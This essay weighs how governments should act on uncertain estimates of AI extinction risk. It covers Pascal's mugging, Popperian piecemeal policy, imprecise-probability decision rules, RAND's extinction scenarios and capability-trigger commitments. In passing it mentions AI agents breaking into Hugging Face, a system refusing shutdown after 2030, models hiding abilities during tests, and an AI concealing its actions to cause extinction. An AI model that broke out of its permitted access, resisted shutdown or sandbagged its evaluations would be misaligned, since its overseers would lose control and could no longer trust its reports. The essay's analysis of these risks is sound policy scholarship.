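A stranger threatens to use magic to kill a quadrillion people unless you give him £5. You think the chance he is telling the truth is only one in a trillion. But a trillionth of a quadrillion is a thousand, so refusing would kill a thousand people on average, and it seems you should pay. If you tell him your credence is even lower, he can name a larger number. Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote a short paper about it. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite happiness outweighs anything you give up by believing.

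Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning behind some of the concern about AI. If extinction would prevent the existence of all the people who might ever live, the loss could be almost unlimited. Suppose the minister's catastrophe would mean a loss of a quadrillion units instead of a thousand. Her policy would then be worth adopting if the risk were above one in 100 trillion, and no evidence could convince her that the risk is lower than that. She can't adopt every safety policy either, because each might have a tiny chance of making extinction more likely, and she has no way to compare such chances.

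One remedy is to limit how bad any outcome can be rated. If no outcome can be rated worse than a million units, the mugger gains nothing by naming bigger numbers. But once a disaster reaches the limit, further deaths no longer count.

Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon proposed treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next 24 hours. But small risks add up. Somebody who ignores a one-in-a-million risk every day for thirty years has ignored a total risk of about 1%.

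As a third remedy, the economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the credence as the claim gets bigger. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a quadrillion others, so a stranger's claim to have put you in that position is about a quadrillion times less likely to be true than a claim to threaten one person. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it might also block the claim that people alive today can determine the whole future, which some people think is supported by good evidence.

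None of these remedies has general support, but somebody who puts the risk from AI at several per cent doesn't need one. A risk of 3% is well above a household's yearly risk of a serious fire, which people routinely insure against. The case for acting doesn't require astronomical harm either. Jones counted only living people and valued their lives at the figure agencies already use for road safety and pollution. Yudkowsky himself thinks doom is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence, so his case doesn't depend on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy, which is why they insist on asking how the 1% was derived.

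A single grant or law may change a 3% risk by only a tiny amount. Suppose a grant lowers it by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, the grant saves eight lives on average, although it will almost certainly make no difference. This resembles Pascal's mugging, except that a million such grants would together lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, while a million payments to the mugger would almost certainly save nobody. The mugging is a more serious problem for someone who thinks the risk itself is one in a trillion and still wants to make AI safety the world's first priority.

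### Can a state act on a number it can't justify?

The minister would be imposing the policy on other people, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that her own credence is therefore not enough to justify it. A bookmaker can offer odds without explaining them because anyone who dislikes the odds can refuse to bet, but citizens can't opt out of a law. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If the minister relies on a forecaster's number, she must be able to explain it to the public, so the forecaster must first explain it to her.

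They think this matters most when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls much harder on some people than others. Their example is a ban on releasing open models, which anybody can download and modify. The ban would harm researchers and small companies that depend on these models, and the minister could only tell them that some experts have a high p(doom) and others don't.

The minister may not even learn from the numbers what the experts meant. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would call someone a techno-optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. They suspect that experts put precise-looking numbers on vague fears, and that officials take only a vague fear from those numbers.

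Their argument doesn't show that the minister's credence of 3% is wrong, because a Bayesian could find it reasonable and still think that a government needs more than its own belief before it coerces people. But governments often act on judgements that reasonable people reject, for example when they go to war or raise interest rates. Allowing companies to build superintelligence also depends on a controversial belief, that the risk is acceptably small, and people can't opt out of that risk any more than they can opt out of a law.

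The argument is strongest against burdensome restrictions on people who haven't harmed anyone, such as those who download open models, and much weaker against rules that can be justified on other grounds. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a minister could cite the break-in, without mentioning p(doom), to justify requiring companies to isolate their tests properly.

### Two replies

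Hickman answers that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable. People can check a forecaster's probabilities for the next few years of AI progress more easily than they can disprove his claim that a danger is "negligible". She argues that someone repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves is no longer entitled to be believed when he calls it hype. She also thinks the exact spread of p(doom) estimates matters less to officials than knowing which events would come before a catastrophe and how much risk they are willing to tolerate.

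This kind of accountability works much better for short-range forecasts than for p(doom) itself, and accuracy on the 2022 tournament's first 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with views about extinction. A forecaster's reputation is also different from a government's duty to explain itself, though probabilities can help with that duty. A minister who says "I think there is a 20% chance that an AI system will copy itself to outside computers by 2028, and I will relax this rule if none does" gives the public a way to hold her to her word, which she would not do by saying only that she is worried.

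Aryeh Englander, a researcher on AI risk, replies that unreliable estimates don't justify inaction either. If nobody can say whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, nobody can say it is small enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments should do something, but a reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked why policies that have to help if the risk is negligible shouldn't also have to help if it is high. A programme to teach officials about AI might be useful if the risk is negligible but do almost nothing about a 10% risk of extinction.

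Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who announces an alien landing without any evidence. Jones asks how people would feel if astronomers had detected an alien spaceship near Saturn on its way to Earth. In his story, nobody could calculate the probability of an attack from past cases, but every government would prepare for one because people had seen the ship. Someone who thinks today's AI systems are like the ship will want governments to act without waiting for a well-founded probability, while those who see ordinary software will first ask what reason there is to expect a catastrophe.

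### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk, for example because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and deliberately leave out why forecasters might underestimate it. They explain that people use high estimates to justify limiting freedom, so those estimates need closer scrutiny. Low estimates would need it too if people used them to justify restrictions.

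This is a reasonable rule for deciding when a state may use force, but a poor way to estimate the risk. A minister who looks only for errors that inflate the estimate will end up with one that is too low, and she will then use it for decisions that restrict nobody, such as how much to spend on research. She could instead estimate the risk as accurately as she can and demand a wider margin before coercing anyone. For example, she might adopt a voluntary programme whenever its expected benefits exceed its costs, but a ban only if they are at least three times as large. If the safety policy in the worked example were a ban, it would then need a risk of at least 3%, so the AI experts' median would only just justify it.

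In other areas of law, the burden of proof falls on whoever creates the danger. A drug company, for example, has to show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it. Under the same rule, an AI company would have to justify its own estimate of the risk before launching a superintelligence. LeCun's 0.01% would then need as much support as Hinton's 10%, and neither is based on a record of past cases. The rule would also have a drawback that Bostrom emphasises. If nobody can show that superintelligence is safe enough, nobody will be allowed to launch it, and people will go on dying of diseases that it might have cured.

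## How can one decide without a single number?

A minister who can't defend any particular p(doom) still has to choose, because carrying on as before is also a choice. Popper thought people could choose rationally without knowing how probable any theory is. He advised them to act on the theory that has best survived criticism so far, to change things in small steps, and to preserve their ability to correct mistakes.

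### Small steps

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering" over attempts to rebuild a society from a blueprint. A piecemeal engineer picks an urgent evil, makes a limited change, compares the result with what she expected, and adjusts. A government can repair or repeal a new unemployment insurance scheme that goes wrong, but if it remakes the whole economy at once, nobody can tell which change did the damage. Popper similarly valued democracy because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed.

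A health ministry could follow this advice without any estimate of the risk from AI. It could let an AI system read X-rays in one hospital, have radiologists check the results, and expand its use only if errors fall. It would also have to keep enough radiologists to return to the old system. Other steps are harder to undo. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. A worldwide licensing authority for AI might be almost as hard to abolish.

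### Salmon's objection

Popper's advice to act on the best-tested theory is harder to defend. In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981), a philosopher of science, describes a physicist on a plane who said that a child's helium balloon would move forwards when the plane accelerated. A stewardess bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that he was wrong, and lost. A false prediction can be valuable to a scientist because it may refute a theory, but the stewardess just lost her Scotch. Salmon argues that a good way to choose theories to test isn't necessarily a good way to choose theories to bet on.

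Popper judged theories by their corroboration, or how well they have stood up to tests so far. He insisted that corroboration can't be used to predict how well a theory will do in future, because that would be induction. Salmon replied that corroboration then gives no reason to rely on a theory in future.

Suppose one theory is that a certain type of AI system always obeys an order to shut down, and another is that it obeys until 2030 and then refuses. Both have passed every test so far. A Popperian would dismiss the second theory as an arbitrary variation on the first. But a minister planning for 2031 wants to know whether arbitrary theories are less likely to be true, and Popper couldn't tell her that they are.

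Popper's follower John Watkins answered that a person who must decide should use the better corroborated theory because she has nothing else to go on. Salmon pointed out that she could toss a coin, or pick the theory with fewer letters. If Watkins meant that she has nothing else *rational* to go on, he was assuming what he had to show. Popper said he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon answered that if no method of prediction has any justification, somebody could equally say that he knew of nothing more rational than Chinese fortune cookies.

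Popper then tried to explain how people could decide what to do without choosing theories. He said they should criticise proposals for action and adopt one that survives. Their criticism would use the best-tested theories, so a medical proposal that ignored modern medicine would fail. He asked why critics should use those theories instead of phrenology, and answered that people should adopt methods of criticism that have themselves withstood severe criticism. Salmon thought this answer assumed the method in question.

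Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, agrees that Popper contradicted himself, but would keep his rejection of induction and drop his advice to act on the best-tested theory. Scientists often act against the best-tested theory. Galileo built a telescope although the most advanced optics of the time implied that nobody could, and Edison made an electric light that experts had called impossible. Frederick concludes that a rational person may act on the best-tested theory or against it. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help a minister decide whether to allow superintelligence.

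Frederick adds that there are better ways to try to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies than jumping out of a tenth-floor window. People who want to refute the theory that superintelligence would kill everyone may have no safer experiment than building it.

### Miller's reply

Miller (2014), in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, calls Salmon's criticism mistaken, though he partly blames Popper's own writings for the confusion. Miller, who wrote the 1983 proof with Popper, denies that people act "on the basis of" theories. Scientific laws help them reject proposals, so the more laws they know, the fewer options they have left. For example, the conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine but doesn't determine which engine an engineer should build.

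On this view, a policy needs no justification when someone first adopts it. But Miller (2007) writes in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction* that it is contrary to reason to keep a policy that doesn't withstand serious criticism. The minister therefore doesn't have to prove that her policy will work, but she must look for objections and take them seriously.

This advice is sensible, but it doesn't solve Salmon's problem. An engineer who rejects a machine because a scientific law rules it out assumes that the law will still hold when she switches the machine on. Miller would say that she conjectures this and that nobody can do better. A Bayesian can't prove it either, since her confidence depends on her prior. But she can say how confident she is, and so compare a small chance of a large loss with a large chance of a small one.

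Miller concedes that Popperians, unlike Bayesians, have no developed theory of decisions under uncertainty and risk, and he calls this perhaps the most difficult question they face. He says it is common sense to choose a proposal that has survived serious scientific criticism if nobody has properly examined the others. If people know how often each option has succeeded, it is common sense to choose the one with the best record. Miller leaves open whether a Popperian can endorse these judgements. When people know next to nothing, he says, trial and error is the only option.

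Nobody has a record of successes and failures with superintelligence, and no proposal for controlling it has survived tests on an actual superintelligence. The minister's situation is therefore close to the one in which Miller recommends trial and error.

### When the first error may be final

People can learn from their errors only if they survive them. Salmon mentions the scientists who built the first nuclear reactor under the stands at the University of Chicago. They had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction or whether it would engulf the city, and perhaps the whole Earth.

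On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled out their reactor's last control rod a little at a time, measured the neutrons after each move, and compared the result with Fermi's calculation. They could use the earlier steps to judge whether the last one would be safe because they had a theory that connected the steps. If the neutron count had risen faster than Fermi calculated, they could have pushed the rod back in.

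AI researchers have no comparable theory connecting the behaviour of weak systems with that of systems that could overpower people. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a system may behave well only until it can win, small steps won't reveal the danger. But if Barnett and colleagues are right that AI will pass through a long middle range, Popper's method may work well. A minister who relies on small steps is therefore betting on a gradual transition, whether or not she gives it a probability.

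Popper's other answer to fatal errors was that people can let their theories die in their place. Just as an engineer can reject a bridge on paper, a Popperian can criticise a plan to build superintelligence before anyone carries it out, by asking the builders how they would notice a failure and what they could still do about it. If they have no answer, one can see without estimating p(doom) that the plan conflicts with Popper's advice to keep the means of correcting errors.

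This is a strong Popperian argument for caution. But one can imagine almost any new technology causing an uncorrectable disaster, and a rule that forbade all such technologies would forbid too much. The minister has to decide which imagined disasters to take seriously. Physics helped in Chicago, but no known scientific law settles the matter for AI. Judging one disaster a serious possibility and another fanciful is very close to judging the first more probable.

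### Using a range

*Die with Your Boots on. Theories, Corroboration, and Rational Prediction* raises Salmon's problem for people who have mapped several possible futures and must choose one to act on. Some Bayesians would let them keep more than one of these futures. A person with an imprecise probability has a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. An option then no longer has a single expected value, so the person needs a new rule for making decisions.

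Suppose, as before, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and that a policy cuts the risk by a tenth. The minister won't choose between the superforecasters and the AI experts, so she puts the risk somewhere between 0.38% and 3%. These are her expected losses, including the cost of the policy:

| | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 3.8 | 30 |
| Policy costing 1 unit | 4.42 | 28 |
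| Policy costing 2 units | 5.42 | 29 |

Under one rule, the minister chooses the option whose worst expected result is least bad. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed which conditions a person's preferences must meet for that person to choose this way. The minister's worst expected loss is 30 units without the policy and 28 or 29 with it, depending on its price, so she adopts it in either case.

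Another rule, which Savage proposed in 1951, is to minimise the greatest regret. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option would have done at the same risk.

| | Regret if the risk is 0.38% | Regret if the risk is 3% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 1: adopt | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Cost 1: reject | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost 2: adopt | 1.62 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Cost 2: reject | 0 | 1 | 1 |

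Both rules favour the policy if it costs 1 unit, but they disagree if it costs 2. At the higher cost, the minister adopts the policy if she minimises her worst loss, which is 29 with the policy and 30 without it. She rejects it if she minimises her greatest regret, which is 1.62 if she adopts the policy and 1 if she doesn't.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, which allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. At either price, the rule allows the minister to adopt or reject the policy, so the minister has to decide on some other ground.

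A range is enough by itself only when every probability in it favours the same option. She should adopt a policy costing less than 0.38 units and reject one costing more than 3. Between those costs she needs a rule, and choosing one means choosing how cautious to be, which has the same effect as choosing a probability. If she guards against the worst result, she will accept a cost of up to 3 units, exactly as if she believed the AI experts. If she minimises regret, she will accept up to 1.69 units, exactly as if she trusted both groups equally and put the risk at 1.69%.

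The minister also has to choose the ends of the range. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 tournament ran from 0.25% to 12%. If she uses that range instead of the two medians, minimising regret favours adopting the policy when it costs 2 units, because rejecting it could now lose her 10 units and adopting it at most 1.75. If she includes everyone from LeCun to Yampolskiy, she would act under the same rule as if the risk were 50%.

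Guarding against the worst doesn't always favour safety measures either. Suppose the minister thinks the policy might raise the risk by a tenth instead of lowering it, and won't say how likely that is. Her worst expected loss with the policy is then 33 units plus its cost, compared with 30 without it, so she rejects the policy even if it is free.

### The case against ranges

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that people who use ranges of probabilities can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose the minister puts the chance of rapid AI progress between 10% and 80%. Somebody offers her a project that gains 15 units if progress is rapid and loses 10 if it is slow. Later she hears of another project that gains 15 if progress is slow and loses 10 if it is rapid.

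| | Expected result at 10% | Expected result at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Project for rapid progress | −7.5 | +10 |
| Project for slow progress | +12.5 | −5 |
| Both | +5 | +5 |

If she takes the projects one at a time and guards against the worst result, she rejects both, even though together they would gain 5 units whatever happened. Someone with a single probability would accept at least one, because the rapid-progress project is worthwhile if the probability of rapid progress is above 40%, and the slow-progress project is worthwhile if it is below 60%.

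Defenders of ranges answer that she should plan for both projects together, and that under the same rule she would then accept both. This works if she knows both are coming, but ministers often have to decide on one project before they know what the next will be.

Wide ranges also make it hard to learn from evidence. If she starts with everything from 0.01% to 99.99% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, her new range runs from 0.03% to 99.997%. The same evidence would move a person from 10% to 25%, but it hardly affects what she should do. Someone who really believes that the risk could be anything is almost impossible to persuade, even if her position sounds modest.

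These are good reasons to keep a range narrow and to plan ahead, but they don't give the minister a single number if she doesn't have one. Choosing 1.69% would protect her from Elga's problem, but the choice would be arbitrary.

### Stating confidence separately

The minister's advisers could instead give her a probability together with a statement of how well they can support it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses two scales for this. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very unlikely" means at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and has no percentages. Authors choose a confidence level by judging how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

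On these scales, the AI experts would call extinction by 2100 very unlikely, and the superforecasters would call it exceptionally unlikely. Both groups would presumably have to add "low confidence". The lowest category is too broad for this subject, because it covers both 0.9% and one in a billion. But using both scales would stop a minister from treating a 3% estimate of extinction like a 3% risk calculated by an insurer.

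Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how intelligence analysts report uncertainty, divided confidence into three parts in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018): how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how far new information might move the estimate. In an experiment, each part affected how national security professionals judged a risky decision.

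The possibility of new information matters most to someone who can wait. Suppose a policy costs 2 units and the minister's probability is 1.69%, so the policy's expected benefit is less than its cost. Suppose also that she thinks the truth is equally likely to be 0.38% or 3%, and a study could tell her which. If the study says 3%, she will adopt the policy and gain 1 unit, and if it says 0.38%, she will reject the policy and lose nothing. The study is therefore worth half a unit to her, as long as waiting does no harm. If instead no study could change her 1.69%, she should spend nothing on research. Her adviser therefore needs to tell her whether a study could change the estimate, as well as the estimate itself.

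But if she has to decide today and can't learn anything more, a Bayesian will say that her confidence makes no difference and that she should act on the 1.69%.

### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should prepare society to absorb unexpected harm instead of trying to prevent one particular catastrophe by limiting who can build powerful AI. They call this preparation resilience. Governments can fund research on risks, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and help defenders use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They think limits on who can build powerful AI would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure.

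Some of these measures can be justified without estimating p(doom). If protecting hospital computers better against ordinary criminals saves more than it costs, the government should pay for it even if AI never poses an existential threat.

The probability of catastrophe matters again when the minister can't afford everything. Suppose she can choose only one of two programmes, each costing 2 units. The resilience programme brings 2 units of ordinary benefits and cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. The other brings no ordinary benefits but cuts the risk by three tenths.

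| | Net benefit if the risk is 0.38% | Net benefit if the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience programme | +0.38 | +3 |
| Programme aimed at catastrophe | −0.86 | +7 |

Resilience is a good investment in both columns, but it is better than the alternative only if the risk is below 1%. The argument that it is useful whatever happens is a reason to choose it over doing nothing, but not over the alternative.

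Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on judgements about how AI will develop. They expect trouble to come gradually and leave people time to recover, which are the conditions in which resilience works best. After the attack on Hugging Face, they admitted they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had never published a percentage for this, but being too confident implies having had some degree of confidence.

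### RAND's attempt at refutation

Researchers at RAND tried a Popperian method. Their leader, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they doubted the value of extinction forecasts for policy, so they started with a hypothesis they could try to refute. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

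The three researchers examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

- **Nuclear weapons.** Even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads, the team thinks some people would survive. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.
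- **Disease.** A germ that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thinks that someone could probably design a combination of germs that kills almost everybody it infects. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off.
- **Climate.** Carbon dioxide wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, but much stronger greenhouse gases could. A few hundred million tonnes would be enough, which is less than the plastic people make in a year.

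The hypothesis therefore held up for nuclear weapons but not clearly for the other two. The team also concluded that to cause extinction, AI would have to acquire that goal, control the necessary physical systems, both persuade people to help and hide what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed.

This list is useful without a p(doom). If all four items are necessary, preventing any one of them is enough, and a government can start with whichever is cheapest to prevent. For example, it could watch for factories making large amounts of the strongest greenhouse gases. The probability of this kind of extinction also can't be higher than the probability of the least likely item.

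Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system in permanent control wouldn't need a sudden attack. It could force some people to kill others, and it would have billions of years to finish. That would make isolated survivors much easier to reach. The RAND study also leaves out futures in which people stay alive but lose control for good.

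A refutation of this kind can show that extinction is possible, but a minister also needs to know how seriously to take that. Vermeer uses words of probability throughout the article, writing that the effects of nuclear war would "most likely" fall short of extinction and that somebody could "probably" design the germs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarised the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

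He also rejects shutting down AI development, arguing that people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". That conclusion doesn't follow from the scenarios. He would hardly draw it if he thought extinction was 50% likely, so he must think the risk is low enough for the benefits to outweigh it. His more modest advice is to reduce nuclear stockpiles, restrict the gases, watch for pandemics and invest in AI safety. This advice depends much less on that judgement, since most of it would be worth following even without AI.

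### Commitments with triggers

A company or government can promise to take certain precautions if tests show that an AI system has a certain ability, rather than estimating the danger in advance. For example, a company might promise not to release a model without much stronger safeguards if the model can significantly help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Anthropic published a policy based on ability thresholds like this one in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish their own.

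People who disagree about p(doom) can agree on a trigger. Someone at 1% and someone at 50% may both accept strict rules that take effect if an AI shows a dangerous ability, the first because she doesn't expect to see it soon and the second because she does. Setting a trigger also resembles Popper's advice, since the company states in advance what observation would make it change course.

But a test can miss what it is looking for. Suppose a test flags 90% of models that have the dangerous ability and, by mistake, 20% of models that don't. If the company thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance its new model had the ability, and the test doesn't flag it, the chance falls to

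(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.01 / 0.73 = 1.4%.

If the company had started at 50%, the same result would leave an 11% chance that the model has the ability. So whether passing the test is reassuring enough depends on the company's prior and on how much harm it thinks the ability could do. If the model can recognise a test and hide its abilities, the 90% detection rate is too high, and the 11% is therefore too low.

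Anthropic had to make a judgement of this kind in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4. The company hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping to make weapons, but said it could no longer rule this out. Since no test could reduce the probability to zero, ruling it out requires somebody to decide how small a remaining chance is small enough.

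Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, with a safety margin so that the tests would detect warning signs before a model became dangerous. The margin needed depends on how far a model's abilities might jump between two tests. If a dangerous ability appears, the company still has to judge whether the promised safeguards will hold, while competition gives it a reason to change what it promised.

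These probabilities are about whether a model has a certain ability and whether a safeguard will stop people from misusing it. Researchers can check many of them within months by giving the model harder tests or paying outsiders to try to break the safeguard. If a company gives each of a hundred models a 1.4% chance of having the ability and later finds it in twenty of them, it will know that its tests are bad.
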